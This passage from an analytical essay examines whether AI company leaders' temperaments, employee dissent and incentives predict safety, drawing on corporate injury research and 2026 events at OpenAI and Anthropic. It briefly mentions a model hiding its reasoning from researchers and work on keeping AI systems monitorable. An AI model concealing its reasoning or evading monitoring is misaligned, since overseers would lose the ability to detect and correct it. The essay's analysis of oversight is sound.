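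Musk and Zuckerberg may provide a cleaner comparison, because Musk endorsed a slowdown and Zuckerberg opposed it, but their companies have made the same commitments. SpaceX and Meta are among six companies that have agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If leaders' beliefs affect how companies carry out the agreement, SpaceX should give its auditors more access than Meta does, or act sooner on what they find.

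## Leaders and employees who object

The auditors at SpaceX and Meta will depend on what the companies' staff are willing to tell them. Chief executives also depend on what staff will tell them, because they rarely see a failed safety test themselves. A leader's attitude can affect whether employees speak up, even though most employees seldom deal with the leader directly.

### From the chief executive to the front line

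Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, studied this influence in 54 organisations in Saskatchewan, Canada, by surveying 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline employees. The organisations had between 15 and 3,085 employees, and 43% were in the public sector, according to Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*.

Each group rated the people above it. Where senior managers thought the chief executive took safety seriously, supervisors were more likely to think the same of senior management. In those organisations, employees reported more support for safety from their supervisors, and employees with supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries. The chief executive therefore influenced injuries indirectly, through the safety climate, which is the part of safety culture that surveys can measure.

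Tucker (2016), in *Leading to Safety*, a longer report on the same project, gives correlations for up to 65 organisations. The chief executive's commitment to safety correlated at 0.63 with that of top management, which correlated at −0.54 with injuries serious enough to cost working time. If chief executives affected injuries only through top management, multiplying the two figures should give the correlation between the chief executive's commitment and injuries:

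0.63 × (−0.54) = −0.34

The measured correlation was −0.33, which fits the theory. The chief executive's commitment therefore accounted for only about 11% of the variation in these injuries (0.33 squared), compared with 29% for top management's commitment. But employees both rated top management and reported the injuries. Someone who has just been hurt may think worse of management, which would inflate the 29% figure.

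The organisations were also unusual. In one round of the survey, 70% of the chief executives had already signed a public safety charter, and only about 1% of roughly 1,000 other organisations responded to a mailed invitation. In the largest dataset, which covered 102 organisations, the chief executive's commitment was not significantly linked to minor injuries. When Tucker followed 31 organisations for a year, the chief executive's commitment correlated at −0.35 with later serious injuries, just short of statistical significance.

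Another measure, whether organisations included safety in senior managers' performance reviews, did slightly better in that test. Organisations that did so had fewer serious injuries a year later (−0.42). In the study of 54 organisations, such reviews also made up for a chief executive whom managers rated as less ethical. A forecaster might therefore learn more from whether AI company executives lose part of their bonus for cutting a safety test short than from the chief executive's character.

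### Power and listening

Employees' warnings have to pass up through layers of management, and a leader who doesn't listen may never hear them. Overconfident leaders may be worse at listening. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, executives who held their stock options too long, a measure of overconfidence, had lower ratings for listening and openness to criticism.

*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) tested whether feeling powerful has a similar effect. In the first experiment, 106 students in 20 teams did a computer simulation of an Everest expedition. Each member had different information about matters such as weather, supplies and health, so teams had to share what they knew to make good decisions. The day before, some team leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone.

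Teammates estimated that those leaders talked for 33% of the time and the other leaders for 19%, which is about an equal share in a team of five. Teammates also rated those leaders as less open to ideas than the others (4.8 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale). Their teams achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

In a second experiment, teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery in which each person had clues that the others lacked. A member who felt powerful hurt the team only when also wearing a name tag marked "LEADER", presumably because teammates felt free to interrupt someone without the tag. The effect seems easy to counter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* describes a further experiment in which leaders became more open, and their teams did better, after the leaders learned that everyone in the group had something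 unique to contribute.

There are good reasons to treat these results cautiously. The gap in talking time is nearly three standard deviations, which is remarkably large for the effect of a few sentences written a day earlier. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, though she denies doing so. The Many Co-Authors project collects her co-authors' accounts of where the data in their joint papers came from, but does not check them.

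Huhtamäki's finding that injuries fell as chief executives became more powerful is also compatible with the experiments, because a powerful leader can order safer machinery without hearing from anyone. But a leader can't respond to signs that a new model is hiding its reasoning unless a researcher reports them, so poor listening probably does more harm at an AI company than in a factory.

### Like-minded management teams

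Leaders also hear fewer objections if the people around them already agree. In *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2023) used voter registration records to study top executives at about 1,500 large American companies. They measured the chance that two executives picked at random from the same team belonged to the same party. In a team of four Republicans and one Democrat, six of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 60%.

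This figure rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points between 2008 and 2020. Executives of the same party were 34% more likely to work at the same company, mostly because people of similar politics increasingly live in the same places. Executives who disagreed politically with most of their team were 3.2 percentage points more likely to leave in a given year than those who agreed with the majority. The typical rate was 13%. Shareholders lost more when these executives left than when others did, which suggests that investors valued having them there.

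Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization?*, found no sign in 235,591 appointments that partisan chief executives hire people who share their politics. Yet in a study of 823 American companies, those with more partisan chief executives had more politically uniform top teams. When a chief executive's partisanship was one standard deviation higher, political similarity within the team was 4% higher and its members were 6% more partisan.

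Hudson attributes this to executives gradually moving towards their leader's politics. By their fifth year together, an executive's donation was 2.3 percentage points more likely to go to the chief executive's party than in their first year. The change was small, and it was not detectable before the fifth year. That delay counts against flattery, since an executive who wanted to please a new boss would presumably start sooner.

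At an AI company, shared views on AI probably matter more than shared party affiliation. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so sorting by location would tend to make their staff politically similar. But people choose between the companies partly because of their views on AI, and those views may also change after they join. If Hudson's explanation applies, a researcher who joins Anthropic doubting that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead might come to believe it after five years of working with people who do.

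### When nobody objects

When everyone on a team worries about the same danger, the team can be safer because somebody may fix a fault before anyone needs to object to it. But a lack of objections can also mean that nobody noticed the fault or that nobody dared to mention it.

Suppose five managers review a model with a serious flaw, and each has a 30% chance of spotting it. If they think independently and speak freely, the chance that nobody objects is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they think so alike that either all of them spot the flaw or none do, that chance rises to 70%.

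Now suppose the managers think independently but fear the chief executive, so that a manager who spots the flaw mentions it only one time in five. Each manager then has a 6% chance of objecting, and the chance that all five stay silent is 0.94⁵, or 73%. An outsider counting silent meetings could hardly tell this team from the like-minded one. But hiring people who think differently, which is what the like-minded team needs, would do little for the frightened team until those people felt safe to speak.

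### Early disputes at OpenAI

Several OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, began leaving in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Many accounts attribute the split to disagreements over safety and commercial pressure. Amodei has said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that pursuing your own is better. Either way, people who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders left to work with others who shared their views, and OpenAI lost a group of employees who were likely to object.

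In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, later said he had withheld information from the board. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. The employees' threat is weak evidence that they trusted him on safety, because the crisis also endangered a share sale that many of them expected to profit from.

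In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and carried Altman's signature.

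The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They asked companies to stop enforcing such promises and to protect staff who raise concerns. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline.

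OpenAI also dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for feedback, and that his memo to the board about weak security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

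According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure they faced, though he did not claim it was fake. He said researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

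Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". At least one other current employee agreed with Coxon.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment, but it had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei then wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development.

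Sceptics often suspect that warnings like Coxon's are meant to make AI companies' products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt, and his denial is supported by the fact that he left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Others rejected the warning itself. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called such worries "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*).

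It is a good sign that Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, could say publicly that Anthropic had no plan for its most serious problem. But he was hardly contradicting Dario Amodei, the chief executive, whose own estimate of the danger is high. A harder test would be an employee publicly disputing something Amodei believes, such as the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. Coxon came close to doing that, but only when he was leaving the company.

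A leader can also weaken an objection by agreeing with it. paddo points out that Amodei agreed with Coxon and then published a plan to keep building, so they disagreed about whether the danger was a reason to stop, not about the facts. Anthropic let in evaluators and paused some releases that autumn, but the Hugging Face break-in and faster AI research would have pushed it towards both decisions anyway.

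### A petition that employers supported

According to Curi, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed several high-profile letters at important moments in the companies' dealings with the government, including "pacing the frontier", an AI workers' petition for regulation.

Supporters can reasonably argue that a rule for everyone would remove the excuse that a rival will go faster. A critic might answer that regulation could protect the companies already in the lead. But the number of signatures is weak evidence of internal dissent, because the signatories asked for limits on the whole industry rather than objecting to a particular decision by their employer. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the petition, so their employees took little risk by signing. A signature from someone at Meta, where Zuckerberg opposed the petition, would be better evidence that an employee is willing to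 disagree with the boss.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. On 9 October, after the three had sent a letter to its safety oversight groups, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

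Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

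Both sides could be partly right. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about who may share them, and someone with good motives can break those rules. But a company can enforce a vague rule mainly against people who annoy its leaders. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rules they broke, so outsiders can't tell which happened here.

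The three researchers' account would look much stronger if evidence showed that OpenAI dismissed them without warning but overlooked similar breaches by people who shared information for commercial reasons, such as impressing a customer.

In November OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators regular access, which fits either account. The company may have objected only to contact with evaluators outside approved channels. It may also have offered the access partly to repair the damage from the dismissals.

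### Researchers' leverage

AI researchers have more power over their employers than most workers do, because the best researchers are scarce. Curi reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their employers also give them unusual freedom to argue about the industry on X. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their top researchers.

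This leverage appears to have changed company policy. The clearest case is Brockman's cancelled donation, and OpenAI's researchers also claim some of the credit for the company's new support for state AI bills. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

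Executives explain the changes differently. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate, but that its policy positions depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. Political pressure had also grown, and executives may have given researchers credit for changes they would have made anyway.

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (trying to change it from inside). A believable threat to leave makes voice more effective, but someone who leaves gives up that influence. Coxon's resignation reached a very large audience, but Anthropic lost an employee who would have objected to its next decision. Hubinger made a similar criticism and kept his job, so he can still object when the company is about to release a model.

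The dismissals at OpenAI show that the leverage employees gain by threatening to leave has limits. The company might find safety researchers easier to replace than people who make models more capable, or it might have thought the breach serious enough to accept the loss. This leverage also doesn't always serve safety. In November 2023, employees used it to defeat a board that had legal control of the company.

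Where researchers have leverage, the chief executive has less discretion, so the chief executive's temperament should be less useful for predicting what the company does. A forecaster who wants to know whether OpenAI will support a bill may do better to ask its senior researchers than to study Altman.

### Counting objections

Counting employees' objections can give a misleading picture of how many safety problems a company has. Suppose company A has 10 safety problems in a year and its employees report 90% of them, which produces nine objections. Company B has 40 problems, but its employees are afraid and report only 20%, which produces eight. Someone who counted objections would rank A as slightly worse, although it has a quarter as many problems.

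Knowing who leaves would help show whether a company punishes dissent. If it does, employees who object should leave more often than colleagues in similar jobs who don't. But this is hard to detect in a single company. If 100 objectors had the 13% yearly departure rate typical of the executives in Fos and colleagues' study, about 13 would leave in a year, give or take three or four by chance. An effect as large as that of political disagreement in the study would add three departures, too few to distinguish from chance.

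It may be easier to observe what happens to objectors who stay. They might be promoted and keep their access to unreleased models, or colleagues might stop inviting them to the meetings where decisions are made. Hubinger's position in a year will therefore be better evidence about Anthropic than Amodei's friendly reply to Coxon.

Employees can be free to object and still have no effect on a decision. Engineers warned against launching *Challenger*, and NASA launched it anyway. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results is better evidence than freedom to speak that staff can affect a release. News of the dismissals came days later, so a company that responds well to a bad test result may still respond badly to an employee who discusses one with outsiders.

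A lack of public objections from SpaceX's AI staff would be weak evidence that they have none. The company dismissed several employees in 2022 after they circulated a letter criticising Musk's public behaviour. Its president said the letter had made other employees feel pressured and bullied. The letter was mostly not about safety, and SpaceX did not yet own an AI company, but its AI staff may remember the dismissals.

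Evaluators who work inside a company could privately ask its employees how many safety problems they noticed in the past year but did not report. If they answered honestly, the total would be one at company A and 32 at company B.

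## How far the corporate findings transfer to AI companies

Even a complete count of safety problems, including those employees never reported, would cover only a handful of AI companies. Studies of other industries cover hundreds or thousands of companies, but those companies differ from AI companies in who leads them, who owns them, how much law applies to them, how hard they compete and what harm they can do. Some of these differences should make a leader's temperament matter more at an AI company, and others should make it matter less or make its effects harder to detect.

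### Founders instead of hired managers

Most of the corporate findings describe hired managers. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) reports that founders headed only 11% of the largest public U.S. companies. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg helped found the companies they run, though Pichai, Nadella and Jassy did not.

Founders seem to be more overconfident than hired chief executives. *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared the two groups at large and mid-sized American companies from 2008 to 2012. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and on earnings calls. They were also more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out too high, and they exercised their stock options in a way that implied they thought their companies were undervalued. The agreement across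 these four measures is fairly persuasive, because Hill and colleagues found that measures of overconfidence usually disagree. But founders may also keep their options out of attachment to the company, or tweet cheerfully to win customers.

If AI leaders are unusually overconfident as a group, their companies may take more risk than the corporate averages suggest, but the trait will be less useful for telling the companies apart. Suppose that overconfidence correlates at 0.3 with accidents across all companies, and that it varies half as much among founders as among chief executives in general. The correlation among founders would then be:

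(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ √(1 − 0.3² + 0.3² × 0.5²) = 0.16

A corporate average could also hide a much larger effect among founders. If overconfidence raised accidents by 10% under hired managers and by 50% under founders, a sample with 11% founders would show an average increase of about 14%.

However, founders' overconfidence does not necessarily lead to more harm. Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, found that founder-led companies took more risk in their operations but less in their finances. Excluding suits by investors, they were also 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points less likely to face a lawsuit in a given year, when the average chance was 19.5%. Nishikawa's explanation is that founders care about their companies' long-term survival and so avoid conduct that could damage them.

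Nishikawa also compared companies before and after their founders left, and found that the chance of a lawsuit was 4.6 to 6 percentage points higher afterwards. People often sue years after the conduct they object to, which weakens this comparison, because lawsuits filed under a successor could easily be over the founder's decisions.

Results from other countries are mixed. In a large survey of Chinese chief executives, *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* found that founders took more risks, but the link was weaker where the chief executive also chaired the board. In Nishikawa's American data, founder-led companies had clearly more volatile share prices only where the founder chaired the board. *Do founder CEOs and overconfidence affect firm risk?* found that overconfidence reduced risk in companies with separate management and supervisory boards. "Risk" in this research usually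 means volatile returns or uncertain investments, which may have little to do with danger to the public.

### Owners, boards and staff with shares

Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so his temperament should affect Meta more than a typical chief executive's affects their company. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation should limit their leaders' influence, because each can choose most or all of the company's directors. But OpenAI's board had legal control in 2023 and still failed to keep Altman out.

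Employees at AI companies often own valuable shares, which could make them less cautious, even though share ownership may improve safety in other workplaces. The Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) reports preliminary evidence that American workplaces with employee share-ownership plans have fewer safety incidents, and that injuries fall about two years after a workplace adopts such a plan. Factory workers who own shares have reason to prevent accidents, which could injure them and cost their company money. An AI researcher with shares gains if an early release succeeds, but outsiders would bear most of the harm if it proved dangerous.

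### Few rules to break

Studies of misconduct depend on laws and on officials who enforce them. An AI company that skips a test for dangerous capabilities may break no law, so its record can stay clean whatever its leader is like.

Suppose a careless leader's company skips ten important tests a year, a careful leader's company skips two, and each skipped test has a 5% chance of leading to a penalty. The careless leader's company will get through 60% of years without a penalty (0.95¹⁰), compared with 90% for the other (0.95²). A single year's penalties would often show no difference between them.

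When few laws apply, leaders have more room to act on their temperament, but much of the evidence that they have done so is also missing. Studies that rely on penalties could therefore underestimate how much leaders matter at AI companies.

### Rivals and the winner's curse

Intense competition narrows leaders' options and affects which kinds of safety work they fund. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies have good commercial reasons to stop chatbots from making things up, since customers notice. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable advantage over rivals, so a company facing intense competition will probably neglect it.

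Competition can also make the front-runner look overconfident. Trout applies the winner's curse from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the company most willing to build powerful AI quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

This can happen even if no leader has an overconfident temperament. Suppose that the true chance of a disaster is 10%, and that five leaders estimate it independently. Their estimates are right on average but typically miss by about four percentage points (the standard deviation). The lowest of five such estimates is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the truth:

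10% − (1.16 × 4%) = 5.4%

The leader with the lowest estimate underestimated the danger by almost half and goes first. Replacing that leader would help only a little, because whoever then had the lowest estimate would go first. An agreement to act on the average of the five estimates would remove the bias.

### Harms too rare to count

Workplace injuries are common enough for managers to learn from them. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) reports an average of 8.1 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers in its sample. At that rate, a factory with 1,000 workers would have about 81 injuries a year, so a manager who let safety slip could see injuries rise within months.

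An AI company might have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a more reckless rival has a 2% chance. The first company would have a 90% chance of going ten years without one and the rival an 82% chance, so their records would probably look identical even though the rival was twice as dangerous.

Overconfidence could do more damage at an AI company than in a factory, because AI leaders get less regular evidence of being wrong than factory managers do. An overconfident AI leader may see years without a disaster as proof of good judgment. Researchers can't wait for catastrophes, so they have to study warning signs such as near misses and shortened tests.

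### What a large difference would be worth

Suppose 20% of AI companies with less partisan leaders commit misconduct in a given year, compared with 30% of those with more partisan leaders. These figures are assumed, but the second is 50% higher than the first, about the difference Fewer and Tarakci reported.

A forecaster picks one company of each kind and predicts that the more partisan leader's company will be the one to offend. If the companies behave independently, there are four possible outcomes:

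| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the more partisan leader's company offends | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% |
| Only the less partisan leader's company offends | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% |
| Both offend | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |
| Neither offends | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |

When exactly one company offends, the forecaster is right 63% of the time:

0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63

This is more accurate than a coin toss, but the forecaster would be wrong more than a third of the time. Knowing the leaders' partisanship would not change the best yes-or-no forecast for either company, because each is more likely than not to avoid an offence.

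Forecasters who give probabilities also gain little from knowing leaders' partisanship. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an offence as 1 and no offence as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave every company a 25% chance of an offence would expect a score of 0.1875. Someone who knew the leaders' partisanship and forecast 20% or 30% accordingly would expect 0.185, an improvement of just over 1%.

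### Ranking five companies

A small number of companies also makes it easy to find patterns by chance. Suppose a researcher ranks five AI companies by their leaders' overconfidence and again by their safety records. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so if the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. Researchers usually count a perfect reversal as equally striking, and the chance of getting one or the other is 2 in 120, or 1.7%.

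With five companies, swapping two that are next to each other in one ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, the perfect match and the four that differ from it by one such swap have a correlation of at least 0.9. Another five are equally close to a perfect reversal, which makes 10 in 120, or 8.3%. This is above the usual 5% limit, so only a perfect match or a perfect reversal can be statistically significant.

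Even a perfect match is weaker evidence if the researcher has tried several traits. With ten unrelated traits, the chance that at least one gives a perfect match or reversal is about 15%. A sixth company would help a good deal, because the probability of getting a ranking with one swap by chance would be only 12 in 720, or 1.7%.

The earlier comparison of five companies' safety ratings with their leaders' fears falls far short of this standard. If Altman ranks just above Hassabis in concern about catastrophe, the rank correlation between concern and safety rating is 0.4. Two unrelated rankings of five companies would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about half the time.

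### Pressure to meet a target

Circumstances may predict safety as well as temperament does, and they are often easier to observe. One example is Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel's finding, mentioned earlier, that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. Missing a forecast can be expensive. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed one by a cent, according to the researchers' summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

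The researchers used more than 35,000 annual injury records from the workplaces of 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They assumed the pressure was greatest at companies that met the forecast exactly or beat it by at most two cents a share. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at these companies, compared with 3.69 at the rest. The 12% figure adjusts for other differences between the companies, and Ozel gave ISHN a range of 10% to 15%.

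Managers seem to have met their targets partly by making people work harder. At the companies under pressure, injuries rose with output per employee and with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The true effect of pressure could be larger than 12%, because a company that rushed its workers and still missed the forecast would count as being under less pressure.

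The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and where companies relied on government contracts. In each case managers had more to lose from an injury. AI companies have few unions, and no insurer automatically raises their premiums after a dangerous test result, so pressure might affect them more.

Pressure can also lead companies to harm outsiders, which more closely resembles the danger from AI. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which companies close to their profit forecasts released 15% more toxic material into the environment.

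For an AI company, the target might be a rival's launch date. A forecaster could check whether testers get less time when a competitor has just released a model. Since this pressure affects every competing company, it may not show which is safest, but it could help predict when a particular company will cut back on safety work.

Pay can create similar incentives. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* examined 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018, measuring how much each chief executive's wealth would grow if the company's share price became more volatile. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 6.7% more workplace violations. Companies averaged 0.406 violations a year, so this is about one extra violation per company every 37 years. Violations also fell after a 2005 accounting change led companies to grant fewer stock options,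 which suggests pay was part of the cause.

### Making executives liable

A court ruling provides some of the best evidence that circumstances affect safety. In January 2009, Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that executives who do not sit on the board owe shareholders the same duties of loyalty and care as directors. This made it easier for shareholders to sue executives such as a compliance chief for ignoring safety rules. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued the company's compliance chief along with its directors.

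Shen and colleagues compared workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces, in the same industries, owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. Their data ran from 2006 to 2011. They estimated the effect of the ruling as:

(change at Delaware companies) − (change at other companies)

Injuries fell by 0.636 per 100 full-time workers relative to the other companies, or 7.8% of the average. Severe injuries fell by 10.5%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the ruling. The fall was larger at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board. Those executives' legal position had changed most, so a larger fall there is what one would expect if the ruling caused it.

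The affected companies were all incorporated in Delaware, so the effects of anything else that happened to Delaware companies in 2009 could be mistaken for the effects of the ruling. The researchers checked the most obvious alternative, the financial crisis, and found no sign that it had hurt Delaware companies more than others.

Chief executives almost always sit on the board, so the ruling did not change their duties. The improvement probably came from the executives below them. A company can therefore become safer without a new chief executive, and changes in its safety are not always due to the person at the top.

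The table compares these results with two earlier findings about leaders' backgrounds.

| Circumstance or background | Difference in injury rate |
|---|---|
| Company just met its profit forecast | About 12% higher |
| Executives became liable to shareholders | 7.8% lower |
| Chief executive had broad career experience | 12.7% lower |
| Chief executive lived through a severe disaster as a child | Almost 24% lower |

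It isn't clear that circumstances such as liability affect safety more than leaders do. But the evidence on liability is better, because judges imposed the change in liability, while boards choose leaders for reasons that may also affect safety.

Liability may have a smaller effect in AI. The executives owe their duties to shareholders, so the threat of a lawsuit encourages caution mainly when an accident would cost the company money. It does less to prevent harm that falls entirely on outsiders. A stock-market listing could make an AI company either more or less safe. Shen and colleagues cite research in which listed companies had safer workplaces than private ones, but a listing would also expose Anthropic to the pressure to meet profit forecasts that Caskey and Ozel studied.

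### Could insurers correct founders' optimism?

Trout proposes using insurance to counteract overconfidence at AI companies. Founders tend to be optimistic, and venture capitalists reward them for taking large gambles. The companies are also too young to have learned from disasters. Insurers estimate risks for a living, and regulators check that they could survive rare catastrophes. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year.

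Insurance could change an overconfident leader's decision without changing the leader's estimate of the harm. In the earlier product launch example, an overconfident leader expects only $30 million of harm and so refuses to spend $50 million on a delay. Suppose the company must insure against the full harm, and the insurer charges an extra $100 million, the true expected harm, for an immediate launch. The leader may think this price absurd but will still wait, because delaying costs $50 million less.

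This works only if the premium depends on how careful the company is. Otherwise insurance could make the company more reckless, because someone else would pay for the damage. Trout concedes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or helped clients hide damaging information. Insurers also have almost no data on AI catastrophes.

Commercial insurers also couldn't fully cover the largest harms. Trout estimates that they could cover at most about $20 billion. If a disaster did $1 trillion of harm, the insurer would pay for about 2% of it, so a premium based on its own expected losses would be far too low to reflect the total harm.

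Overconfident leaders are also the least likely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. Trout therefore favours a law that requires AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. Trout's employer insures AI and has an interest in such a law, though it did not fund the research.

### When a safety manager should doubt the test

Overconfidence is not always a disadvantage in an employee. In *Confidence and Organizations*, Espitia (2026) modelled mathematically when an organisation should prefer a manager who trusts their own information too much or too little. Confidence here differs from optimism, because the people in the model agree on how common danger is and disagree only about how much a warning reveals.

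In one of Espitia's examples, the director of a nuclear plant hires a risk manager. They agree on what to do when the danger is high, but when it is low, the manager would do less than the director wants. In this case the best manager is underconfident.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that danger is high half the time, and that a safety test is right 80% of the time. The director wants to spend $10 million on precautions when danger is high and $4 million when it is low. The manager also wants to spend $10 million when danger is high but only $1 million when it is low. After a reassuring test, a well-calibrated manager spends:

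(0.8 × $1 million) + (0.2 × $10 million) = $2.8 million

An underconfident manager who thinks the test is right only 70% of the time spends $3.7 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Test result | Director's choice | Well-calibrated manager | Underconfident manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Alarming | 8.8 | 8.2 | 7.3 |

The underconfident manager is closer to the director's choice after a reassuring test but further from it after an alarming one. Because the model penalises squared errors, removing the large error of $2.4 million matters more than avoiding the smaller one, and the average squared error falls from 3.06 to 2.25.

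But in the model, spending too much is as bad as spending too little. At a real nuclear plant, spending $1.5 million too little after an alarming test could be much worse than spending $2.4 million too little after a reassuring one. If so, the well-calibrated manager might be the safer choice.

In Espitia's model, overconfidence helps when a manager would otherwise respond too weakly to information. A head of safety at an AI company who hates to delay a popular product might be like this. If they also had too much faith in the tests, they would be more willing to stop a release after a bad result. This doesn't justify hiring a leader who underestimates danger, because everyone in the model agrees on how common danger is.

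### What carries over

Explanations of how leaders and circumstances affect safety should transfer to AI companies better than the sizes of those effects. Caskey and Ozel's explanation requires a target, managers who can make people work faster, and safety checks that take time, and AI companies have all three. But the researchers' own comparisons show that the 12% figure also depends on unions, insurance costs and government contracts, so there is no reason to expect 12% at OpenAI or Google.

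Overconfidence should tend to discourage delay at AI companies too. But the results of the two main studies of overconfidence and accidents conflict on whether it makes accidents more or less likely overall, so neither result is a sound basis for estimating the size of the effect there.

Findings that depend on a particular law or party programme, such as the difference in environmental lawsuits between Republican and Democratic companies, transfer worst.

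### A better test

Researchers could study AI companies directly by tracking them before and after a change of leader. They would ask independent raters to score the old and new leaders' temperaments, using interviews from before either took the job. They would then publish a prediction, for example that testers will get less time under the more overconfident leader. Evaluators inside the companies could record how many days testers had with each finished model and whether the company postponed a release when testers asked for more time.

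The researchers would need to record the date of each decision, to avoid blaming a successor for the founder's choices. They would also need to compare the company with its rivals, since new laws or a major accident could change testing everywhere. Suppose that testers' average time rises from 12 days to 20 after a company changes leaders, and from 10 days to 15 at four rivals that kept theirs. The estimated effect of the change is:

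(20 − 12) − (15 − 10) = 3 days

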